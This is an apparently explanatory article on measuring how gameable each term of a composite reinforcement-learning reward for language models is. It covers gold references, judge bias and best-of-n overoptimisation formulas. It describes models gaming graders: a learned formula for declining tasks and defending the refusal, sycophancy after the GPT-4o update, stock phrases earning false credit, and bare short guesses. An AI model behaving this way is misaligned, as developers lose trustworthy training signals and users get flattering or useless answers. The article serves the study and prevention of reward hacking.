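# Measuring how easily each term of a composite reward can be gamed

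## Composite rewards and what it means to game one term

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The rating, called the reward, seldom comes from a single source, because developers want answers that are correct, helpful, safe and of a sensible length. They score each quality separately and add up the scores. The total is a composite reward, and each score is a term.

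The terms of a composite reward differ in how easily a model can game them during training. Some rise only when responses improve, but others rise just as readily when responses merely look better. A large weight on a term of the second kind teaches the model to produce responses that only look better. Researchers can measure how easily each term can be gamed before anyone sets the terms' weights.

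### The weighted sum

For a prompt x and a response y, a composite reward with k terms usually takes this form:

R(x, y) = w₁·r₁(x, y) + w₂·r₂(x, y) + … + wₖ·rₖ(x, y)

Each r is the score of one term, and each w is that term's weight, which the developer sets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward from a rubric the same way, with each written requirement, or rubric criterion, contributing its score times its weight.

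The reward for a model that fixes bugs in programs might have four terms. A reward model (a second model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer) rates helpfulness from 0 to 1. A language model judge gives 1 if the response meets one rubric criterion, "explains the cause of the bug", and 0 if it doesn't. A test program runs the code and gives 1 if it works. A length penalty subtracts a thousandth of a point per token (a word or piece of a word). With weights of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, three possible responses score as follows.

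| Response | Reward model | Criterion | Test | Length | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working fix, explained, 400 tokens | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Broken fix, confident invented explanation, 200 tokens | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Broken fix that admits the cause is unclear, 200 tokens | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The working fix scores highest on an easy bug, but on a hard bug the model may produce no working fix, leaving only the two broken ones. Training then reinforces the one with the invented explanation, which scores a full point higher. This can happen because the terms are summed, so a response can earn reward on one term even if it earns none on the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same weakness in a real reward for a tool-using model, calling it "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one". That reward is a linear sum of terms for correctness,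 grounding, cost and redundancy.

### Policies, graders and optimisation

The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A grader is whatever assigns a term its score, such as a reward model, a judge with a rubric or a test program. RL changes the policy, while best-of-n sampling draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Both are optimisers, and either can apply more optimisation pressure, for example through more training steps or more samples.

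KL divergence is a common measure of that pressure. It shows how far the optimised policy has moved from the initial policy, and is calculated by averaging log(new probability / old probability) over responses sampled from the optimised policy. For best-of-n, the value depends only on n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at 1,000 samples and about 10 at 60,000. They also found that RL produces a far larger KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so KL can be used to compare two runs of the same optimiser but is a poor way to compare different optimisers.

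The proxy score is the score being optimised, which stands in for the quality the developer wants. A gold score is an independent, more trusted score that nobody optimises, used to check whether proxy gains are real. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between true and proxy reward the proxy gap, and link its growth to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the value of a term at which overoptimisation begins its proxy point.

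### Gameability

The gameability of a term is how far its score can rise, under a stated kind and amount of optimisation, without a matching rise in gold score. To put a number on it, optimise term k alone from the starting policy, up to a budget B of samples, steps or KL. Let Δrₖ(B) be the gain in the term's score and Δg(B) the gain in gold score, each divided by its standard deviation under the starting policy. Then one simple measure is:

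gameabilityₖ(B) = Δrₖ(B) − Δg(B)

An older definition, from Skalse and colleagues, does not include a budget. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) restates it to say that a proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. The definition doesn't account for how hard the bad policy is to reach, so it cannot show which of two flawed terms is more dangerous in a given training run.

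Whether a term gets gamed depends mostly on whether training reaches a policy that exploits it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, in a simplified model (one prompt, exact gradients), wrong rewards on responses the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training. The result holds only if the starting probability of those responses is low enough, and the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. A low starting probability therefore protects a term only for a limited amount of training. Li and colleagues observed this limit in experiments where shortcuts that were very rare under the starting policy came to dominate it once a reward had reinforced them.

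Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time in a language-model judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. They trained the same small model against the judge in eight settings, with a bonus of the same size in each. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six settings and never appeared in the other two. If every run had stopped at step 300, only three of the eight biases would have been exploited. A claim that a term is gameable therefore means little unless it specifies the optimiser and the training budget.

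### Accuracy, noise and importance are different properties

Graders are usually checked for accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary responses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by corrupting different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold reward for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the performance of the optimised policies was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a standard RL algorithm, but reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence to the contrary, that reward models with equal validation loss are about equally robust to optimisation, but their models all shared one architecture and one source of labels, which the terms of a composite reward rarely do.

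Two graders can be equally accurate even when one is easier to game. Suppose two graders each judge the same 1,000 responses, of which 500 are right and 500 wrong. Both credit all the right responses and 50 of the wrong ones, so both are 95% accurate. Grader A's false credits are random, so any wrong response has a one-in-ten chance of being credited. Grader B credits a wrong response exactly when it opens with a certain stock phrase, which one in ten of both the right and the wrong responses do.

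Under A, a policy can raise its score only by getting more answers right. Under B, a response with the phrase always scores 1, while a response without it scores 1 only half the time. RL therefore reinforces the phrase along with correctness, and the phrase is much easier to learn. Once every response opens with it, they all score 1 and the reward no longer favours right answers. Best-of-n, however, gives nearly the same results with either grader. If every prompt has this same mix, 500 of every 550 credited responses are right under either grader, however many samples are drawn.

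*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes a real experiment of this kind by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems. False credit for the word "python" cut the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. With false credit for opening with "Certainly", the share stalled at 64.3%. When the grader gave the false credit only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The damage tracked how often the trigger initially appeared multiplied by how much extra reward it earned, and accuracy on ordinary responses does not measure either factor separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that a reward model has to be reliable in the regions where optimisation will lead.

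Grader A's errors are random noise, which mostly slows learning. If a grader credits wrong responses at rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at rate ρ⁻, independently of anything else in the response, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is 0.9 for A. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, but this kind of failure does not require a trick that the policy can repeat.

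Noise complicates the measurement because best-of-n will pick some responses whose scores are high by chance. Gao and colleagues analyze the case where the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both the gold score and the noise normally distributed. The gold score then rises by a fixed fraction of every proxy gain. That fraction is the gold score's variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances, so if the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain a fall in the gold score as the proxy rises. If a grader makes independent errors on each call, scoring the selected responses again gives scores that aren't inflated by the selection.

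A term can be highly gameable even if it matters little and its grader makes no errors. Li and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems and, with equal weight, for responses under 200 tokens. A program can count tokens perfectly, but the policy still learned to give bare guesses about nine tokens long. By the end of training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 22% of test problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when trained on correctness alone.

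### Why the measurement comes before the weights

Raising term k by one point adds wₖ points of reward, so a larger weight puts more pressure on the term. Suppose a developer considers safety most important and gives the safety check three times the weight of the tests. If a stock disclaimer satisfies the check, adding one earns three times as much reward as writing a working program. Weights chosen by importance alone can therefore put the most pressure on the term that is easiest to game.

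Trying out weights on the full composite is a poor substitute for measuring each term. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the sum discards information about individual terms, that terms stop being useful at different values, and that the best weighting depends on how long training lasts. Weights that look good after a short trial may therefore be wrong for the real run.

Giving a term a small weight doesn't always prevent gaming either. Many developers train with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt and divides the difference by the spread of the scores. On a hard prompt where every response in the group is wrong, a brevity bonus may be all that separates the scores, and after the division a bonus of 0.1 counts as much as a bonus of 1. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on a deliberately flawed term that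 rewarded negative answers. Every weight led to nearly 100% negative answers on their smaller model, though a weight of 0.1 was safe on the larger one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case from a deployed product involves this balance between signals. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

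OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes RL on reward signals from several sources, in which the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that user ratings can favour agreeable responses and that the changes, taken together, "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

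This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company published no weights and named other possible causes, including changes to how the model used memory, so the case does not prove that the ratings signal alone caused the problem. It is more useful as an example of how checks can miss a fault. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The trial with a small group of users also looked good, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that the new signal rewarded. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and although some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, OpenAI launched anyway. Testing the ratings signal by itself would have exposed the problem only if the gold score counted flattery as a fault.

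### Three ways to measure it

Researchers have developed three kinds of measurement. In single-term optimisation, researchers train or sample against one term and track a gold score as that term rises. Moskovitz and colleagues did this for each of their two terms before combining them. A direct search for exploits skips the training and looks for bad responses that score well. In *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, an attack on a rubric succeeds if the response earns full reward and an independent judge confirms a defect that substantially lowers its quality. False-credit counts come from a pilot run on the reward itself. When the policy starts earning credit for criteria it used to miss, stronger graders check whether it deserves that credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns that count into an exploitation rate, the rubric-weighted share of newly credited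 criteria for which the credit is incorrect.

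## Choosing the reference score that reveals gaming

Optimising a term, searching for exploits and counting false credit all require a gold score for comparison. Of the two gains in the gameability formula, only the gold gain, Δg, can reveal gaming. A poor gold score can make an easily gamed term look sound, or a sound term look gamed. Every gold score measures quality imperfectly, so researchers must choose which errors to tolerate based on what they want to check.

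### Is the term accurate, and is more of it better?

Researchers use a term-level reference to check whether a term measures what it is meant to measure, such as whether a response really met a rubric criterion. They use a whole-answer reference to check whether responses get better overall as the term's score rises, which they may not, even if the term passes the first check.

Suppose a medical assistant's reward includes the criterion "lists the drug's possible side effects". At the start, 40% of responses meet it, and after a developer optimises this term alone, 95% do. Pharmacists check the responses and agree with the grader every time. The initial scores, 1 for 40% of responses and 0 for the rest, have a standard deviation of 0.49, so the term has gained 0.55/0.49 = 1.12 standard deviations. The pharmacists' scores have risen by the same amount, so gameability is 0.

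The pharmacists then rate the whole answers out of 10 without seeing the rubric. The average falls from 6.0 to 5.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5, because long lists of rare side effects now crowd out the dosage advice that patients asked for. The gold gain is −0.4 and gameability is 1.52. The grader is already right, so a better one wouldn't help. The developer needs to give the criterion less weight or stop rewarding it beyond some point. If the pharmacists had rejected many of the credits, the developer would have needed to fix the grader.

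*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar split in a real medical run, with a panel of three frontier models as the reference. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. If several terms have changed, a whole-answer verdict can't show which one is at fault, which is one reason to optimise terms one at a time.

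### The available references

Human experts are the most trusted reference and the most expensive. They can make either check and may notice an exploit that nobody thought to look for, but few developers can afford to have them grade more than a small sample. They also disagree with each other, so one expert's grades are noisy. Experts can instead write the criteria and leave the grading to a model, which allows a larger sample but makes the model's mistakes part of the gold score. For example, physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,000 medical prompts.

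A larger reward model can score every response at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues used one as a synthetic gold score, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did the same with a 7-billion-parameter model and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. Scoring took about 18 hours for each 35-hour training run. In such experiments the larger model is right by definition, because its scores also determine the labels used to train the proxies. A developer testing a real term can't assume that the larger model is right, and one trained on similar preference data may well share the smaller model's bias toward long or confident answers.

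Language model judges can grade open-ended text and can make either check, depending on their instructions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a gold judge from a different model family than the training judge. It cost 20 times as much, so it was run only every 20 steps. A panel of several such judges costs several times as much as one, and its typical weakness is that the members make the same mistakes.

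Held-out metrics are scores that play no part in the reward, such as results on a benchmark with an answer key. They are easy to run but cover only tasks that have a key, and scoring against a key can also mislead. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against judges that were not given the correct answers, and used the answer key as the gold score. In a check of 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the key had rejected, 5.7% had been rejected because of errors by the program that extracts the final answer. The gold score also depended on how the model generated answers. In two runs, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 percentage points within 50 steps, but accuracy did not detectably change when the model always chose its most probable next token, which means the model had mostly become more consistent.

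For code, the reference score can come from hidden tests, which don't count toward the policy's reward. They take little compute to run, and code style doesn't affect their results. They cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, so an incorrect program can pass. A correct program can also fail if a test requires an output format that the task didn't state. Hidden tests written by the author of the visible ones are likely to miss the same cases.

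Researchers can also do without a reference score by planting the flaw themselves, as Wang and colleagues did with their biased judges. The researchers then know exactly what gaming will look like, but they can't use this method to find flaws already present in a real term.

### Why average agreement is a poor guide

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a judge's average agreement with trusted labels shows how well it selects responses, using 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, but picking its top-scored response gave only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would give over a random pick.

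Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew poor responses from every model, and the judge scored all of those low, which raised the correlation without helping anyone choose between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores to about two-thirds of pairs. In a separate test on pairs, asking the judge to compare two responses raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Landesberg studied selection and did not train a policy, but GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, so it probably has the same weakness.

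Agreement also depends on which models wrote the test responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and notes that this share can change with the pairs. Benchmarks contain responses from other models, while RL applies the reward model only to the current policy's responses. Still, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy strongly predicts best-of-n results, although RL results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model.

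### The high-scoring tail

Optimisation favours responses with high scores, so a grader's errors matter most on those responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the usual RL objective, which maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its proxy score. A smaller β allows more optimisation, and high-scoring responses then come to dominate.

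To see the effect of errors, suppose that both proxy and gold scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the starting policy's responses, so that a gold score of 0.9 means a response beats 90% of them. Let h(u) be the gold score of a response with proxy score u. Zhang and colleagues show that the KL divergence then depends only on β, however badly the proxy shuffles the responses, and that the average gold score after optimisation is:

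∫₀¹ h(u)·exp(u/β) du / [β·(exp(1/β) − 1)]

The exponential gives errors at high u far more influence than errors at low u. The table applies the formula to three imaginary graders, with β at 0.1 (a KL of 1.3 nats) and at 0.01 (3.6 nats). The starting policy's average gold score is 0.5.

| Grader | Correlation with gold | Gold score at 1.3 nats | Gold score at 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
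| Ranks the worse half in reverse order | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Swaps the best 1% with the worst 1% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The grader that swaps 1% at each end agrees better with the gold score than the one that reverses half the ranking. It still looks useful at the lower optimisation pressure, but strong optimisation against it leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. Zhang and colleagues' curves show the same pattern. A proxy that reverses the order of the best responses looks acceptable at small KL but fails as KL grows, while one that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL.

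The derivation assumes that responses of equal quality receive equal proxy scores, but real exploits violate this assumption. The formula still holds if h(u) is the average gold score of all responses with proxy score u. However, the exponential weight depends on the proxy score, so the responses to check are those the grader rates highest, including the bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea in training. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing either two strong responses or two weaker ones. The original rubrics picked the better response in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% from a stronger one, counting ties as errors. Refining with one weaker pair improved accuracy more on the weaker model's responses, and refining with one strong pair improved it more on the stronger model's. Training with the rubrics refined on the strong pair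 produced the better policy on all four prompt sets. On medical prompts, that policy beat a fixed opponent 26.5% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the weaker pair.

Accuracy in the tail doesn't perfectly predict training results. Rubrics refined with four varied strong pairs were slightly less accurate on the stronger model's responses than those refined with four ordinary strong pairs (47.9% against 49.2%), yet they trained better policies. GPT-4.1 also judged the final win rates, so the rubrics and the reference may share some preferences. Scores also rose on two professional benchmarks with rubrics curated by experts, so shared preferences are less likely to explain the whole gain.

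### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Wolf and colleagues also argue that mean scores miss differences in the tail. They studied iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy. They compared the proxy with the gold reward model using the whole distribution of scores that each gave to the policy's responses.

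They first standardise each set of scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Two reward functions that differ only in scale and offset rank policies identically, and standardising makes them equal. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which for proxy scores a and gold scores b is:

MMD² = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 × average of k(a, b)

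Here a and a′ are two different proxy scores, b and b′ are two different gold scores, and k measures how close two scores are. Wolf and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2ℓ²), which is 1 for equal scores and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length ℓ. If the two distributions are the same, a proxy score is on average as close to a gold score as to another proxy score, and the terms cancel. If one grader has a long tail of high scores that the other lacks, the MMD is positive even if the means and variances match.

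The experiment ran four rounds of training on a 410-million-parameter policy and scored its responses to 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps. The gap between the mean proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, though little after the third. Within each round, the MMD fell, then rose once the policy had moved far from its starting point, most sharply in the first round. The gold score dropped below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth, although some overoptimisation remained.

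The MMD compares two collections of scores without matching them response by response, which is a serious limitation. All three graders in the table above give exactly the same spread of scores as the gold score, so each has an MMD of zero, including the one that ruins the policy. A rising MMD is a useful warning, but a low one doesn't show that a term is hard to game. Comparing the grader's score with the gold score on each top-rated response would reveal the swap immediately.

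### Errors that the grader and the reference share

If the reference rewards the same trick as the grader, the gold score rises along with the proxy and the measured gameability shrinks. It drops to zero if the reference rewards the trick fully.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning showed ordinary overoptimisation. Policies trained against judges that had also learned from the gold judge's reasoning kept gaining gold score, which looked like success. Reading the responses revealed that the policy had learned a formula for declining the task and defending that choice. The formula worked on both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, the default judge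 on a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Both judges come from OpenAI, so the benchmark was hardly an independent check. The two kinds of smaller judge had differed much less in their agreement with the gold judge on an ordinary test set.

A panel reduces this risk less than its size suggests. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

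effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Human annotators were more independent, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, though the reference was itself a human majority.

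The evidence is mixed on whether judges from different model families make more independent errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 across families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found no such benefit among frontier models. Their GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Between frontier judges and small open models, the error correlation was only 0.07. A panel of both had 3.8 effective votes, against 1.4 for the three frontier judges, but its majority verdict was slightly less accurate.

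A gap between the training judge's score and the gold judge's score is stronger evidence of gaming than a rise in both is of improvement, because an error the judges share can also raise both scores. Yang and colleagues saw their gold score peak at 31.2% around step 240 and then decline, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. They argue that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve but couldn't cause the decline. They concede that the gold judge's errors might change as the policy changes, so they also examined individual criteria and the responses themselves, which had turned into templates.

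### Checking the reference

People should read some of the optimised responses, starting with those the grader scores highest. The sample can be small, because successful optimisation makes an exploit common. If a tenth of the responses use it, someone who reads 30 has a 96% chance of seeing it. People should mostly read responses the grader credited, since judges err mainly by accepting bad responses. In results that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge of science answers had a false-positive rate of 19.8% and a false-negative rate of 4.4%, measured against a panel of frontier models.

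A reference from another model family is useful, but it may still share the grader's errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and identify the errors that judges share. A developer can use the same test to compare a candidate reference with the grader. If the two tend to be wrong on the same responses, a reference with different errors will reveal more gaming, even if it is somewhat less accurate. The set should include optimised responses, because ordinary ones may not contain the exploit.

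Agreement also needs measuring again after optimisation. In Wang's mathematics experiment, a 7-billion-parameter judge initially accepted 16–22% of wrong answers, depending on the policy, and 47–54% after 100 to 150 training steps. For a 3-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the rate rose from 27–36% to 78–86%. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to be fooled less later, but the initial test understated the eventual error rate by a factor of two to three. These were small models on one kind of problem, so the size of the change will differ elsewhere. The reference also needs retesting against human labels after optimisation, since the policy may have learned to fool it too.

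## How true quality changes as a single term is optimised

Once a developer has a gold score, the most direct way to test a term is to optimise it alone and measure how much the gold score rises with it, and when further optimisation starts to lower the gold score.

### The procedure

1. Choose a starting policy, a set of prompts and a gold score, and keep them the same for every term.
2. Give one term a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0.
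3. Optimise that term at increasing pressure. With best-of-n, this means raising n from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. With RL, it means saving the policy at regular intervals during training.
4. At each level of pressure, score the outputs with both the term and the gold reference, and average over the prompts.
5. Subtract the starting policy's average from each score, and divide by the standard deviation under the starting policy.
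6. Plot both gains against the pressure, then repeat the procedure for the next term.

The weights on the other terms must be zero because one term can hide another's weakness. If a reward model favours long answers, a length penalty will restrain the policy and make the reward model look harder to game than it is.

Step 4 averages over many prompts because the gold score on a single prompt changes erratically as n increases, and only the average gives a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, the answer the reward model scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a muddled answer about a tornado (−0.34), and at n = 30,000 it was one about potholes (0.55).

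### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues introduced this kind of measurement for reward models. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of data points they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO.

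The gold score typically rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and optimising them barely improved the gold score. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, probably because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

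Most of the RL runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but a penalty that halts a run before the gold score peaks would hide the peak that the test is meant to find.

### The two formulas and their peaks

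Gao and colleagues found that the curves were simplest when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence, which they call d. Their formulas for the gain in gold score are:

Best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

RL: gold = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of d, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. The researchers attribute the shrinking mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. They fitted the two coefficients separately for best-of-n and RL. With best-of-n, both coefficients changed with the size of the proxy, but with RL a single α fitted proxies of every size and only β changed. β fell steadily as the proxies grew. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

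For best-of-n, the slope of the gold gain is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (One figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the peak's location.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance to the peak. At a distance x past the peak, the gain is βx² below its maximum.

For RL, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d* = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is βd*. Past the peak, the slope is −β log(d/d*), so the decline steepens more slowly than under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues note that the RL formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

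Predicting an RL peak from the early part of a run is risky because the KL at the peak depends exponentially on α/β. The peak is at 55 nats if α/β is 3 and at 99 nats if it is 3.3, so a 10% error in the fitted ratio can nearly double the predicted KL. A developer should therefore keep training until the gold score visibly falls or the run reaches the planned budget.

### Why best-of-n is the cheap test

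Best-of-n requires no training, and its KL has a known upper bound. Suppose no two responses get the same score, and let u be a response's percentile in the term's score, from 0 to 1. The best of n responses lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The density is 1 everywhere under the starting policy. The KL is therefore the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected responses, which equals the formula given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL never exceeds this value, even when scores tie.

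One pool of responses can also serve every term. A developer draws N responses to each prompt from the starting policy and scores them all with each term. To find the gold score at any n up to N, sort the responses from lowest to highest on the term in question, and let gᵢ be the gold score of the response in position i. The average gold score of the winner over all possible groups of n is:

gold(n) = Σ gᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

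C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that response i has the highest score in a random group of n. With ten terms, this method needs eleven sets of scores, whereas RL would need ten training runs.

The developer can skip most of the gold scoring at high n. If N is 1,000 and n is 100, the winner is among the 50 responses that score highest on the term more than 99% of the time. Human experts could grade only those 50, although they would still need to grade a random sample from the whole pool to estimate the curve at low n.

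The main limit of best-of-n is how far it can optimise a term. Each extra nat of KL requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so even 60,000 samples reach only 10 nats. RL can go much further, and it can reinforce behaviour too rare for sampling to find, so a term that holds up under best-of-n can still be gamed under RL.

Another limitation of yes/no terms, such as a single rubric criterion, is that the gold score on a given prompt cannot rise and then fall as n grows. Suppose that 40% of the responses to a prompt meet the criterion. As n grows, best-of-n selects a response that meets it more often, but chooses at random among those that do. The gold score therefore moves steadily toward the average for those responses and levels off. The KL cannot exceed log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, even though the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Averaging several grader calls gives a finer score, which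 lets best-of-n distinguish among the responses that pass.

### Two terms compared

In this illustrative example, term A has α = 1.0 and β = 0.2, and term B has α = 1.2 and β = 0.6. All gains are in standard deviations. The table assumes that both terms' scores are normally distributed, so best-of-n raises them by the same amount.

| n | d | Gain in the term's own score | Gold gain from A | Gold gain from B |
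|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.64 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.34 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

B raises the gold score more than A does until d = 0.5, which lies between n = 2 and n = 3. B's gain peaks at 0.6 when d = 1 (n of about 6) and falls to zero by d = 2. A's gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (n of about 1,400). A developer who tried only best-of-2 would rank B slightly ahead or call it a tie. At n = 4, A correctly ranks above B, but B still looks useful, and it looks as if further optimisation would help. Gameability, the term's gain minus the gold gain, is about 0.15 for both terms at n = 2. At n = 1,400 it is 2.1 for A and 4.1 for B.

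A developer can compare terms by where the gold score peaks, how much it has gained by then, and how steeply it falls afterwards. The peak's location shows how much pressure can be applied before the gold score starts to fall, and the term's own value there is its proxy point. The height shows the gain if training stops at the peak. The slope shows how much is lost if training continues past it. One unit of d beyond the peak lowers the gold score by 0.2 with A and 0.6 with B. If a curve is still rising at the highest pressure tested, that pressure and the gain there are only lower bounds on the peak's location and height.

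Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if gold scores are normally distributed, no selection method can raise them by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations, which is 1.41d. At the start, A's gold gain is 71% of this ceiling and B's is 85%. At d = 2, A's is 42% and B's is zero.

### Scales that mislead

A term's score can differ from the gold score without being gamed. If a judge gives every response 20 points too many, it still ranks them perfectly, and optimising its score does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) therefore suggests reporting how much the gap has grown since the starting policy. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the training judge's score was 29 percentage points above the gold judge's at the start and the gap later grew to 44, so only the extra 15 points can be a result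 of training.

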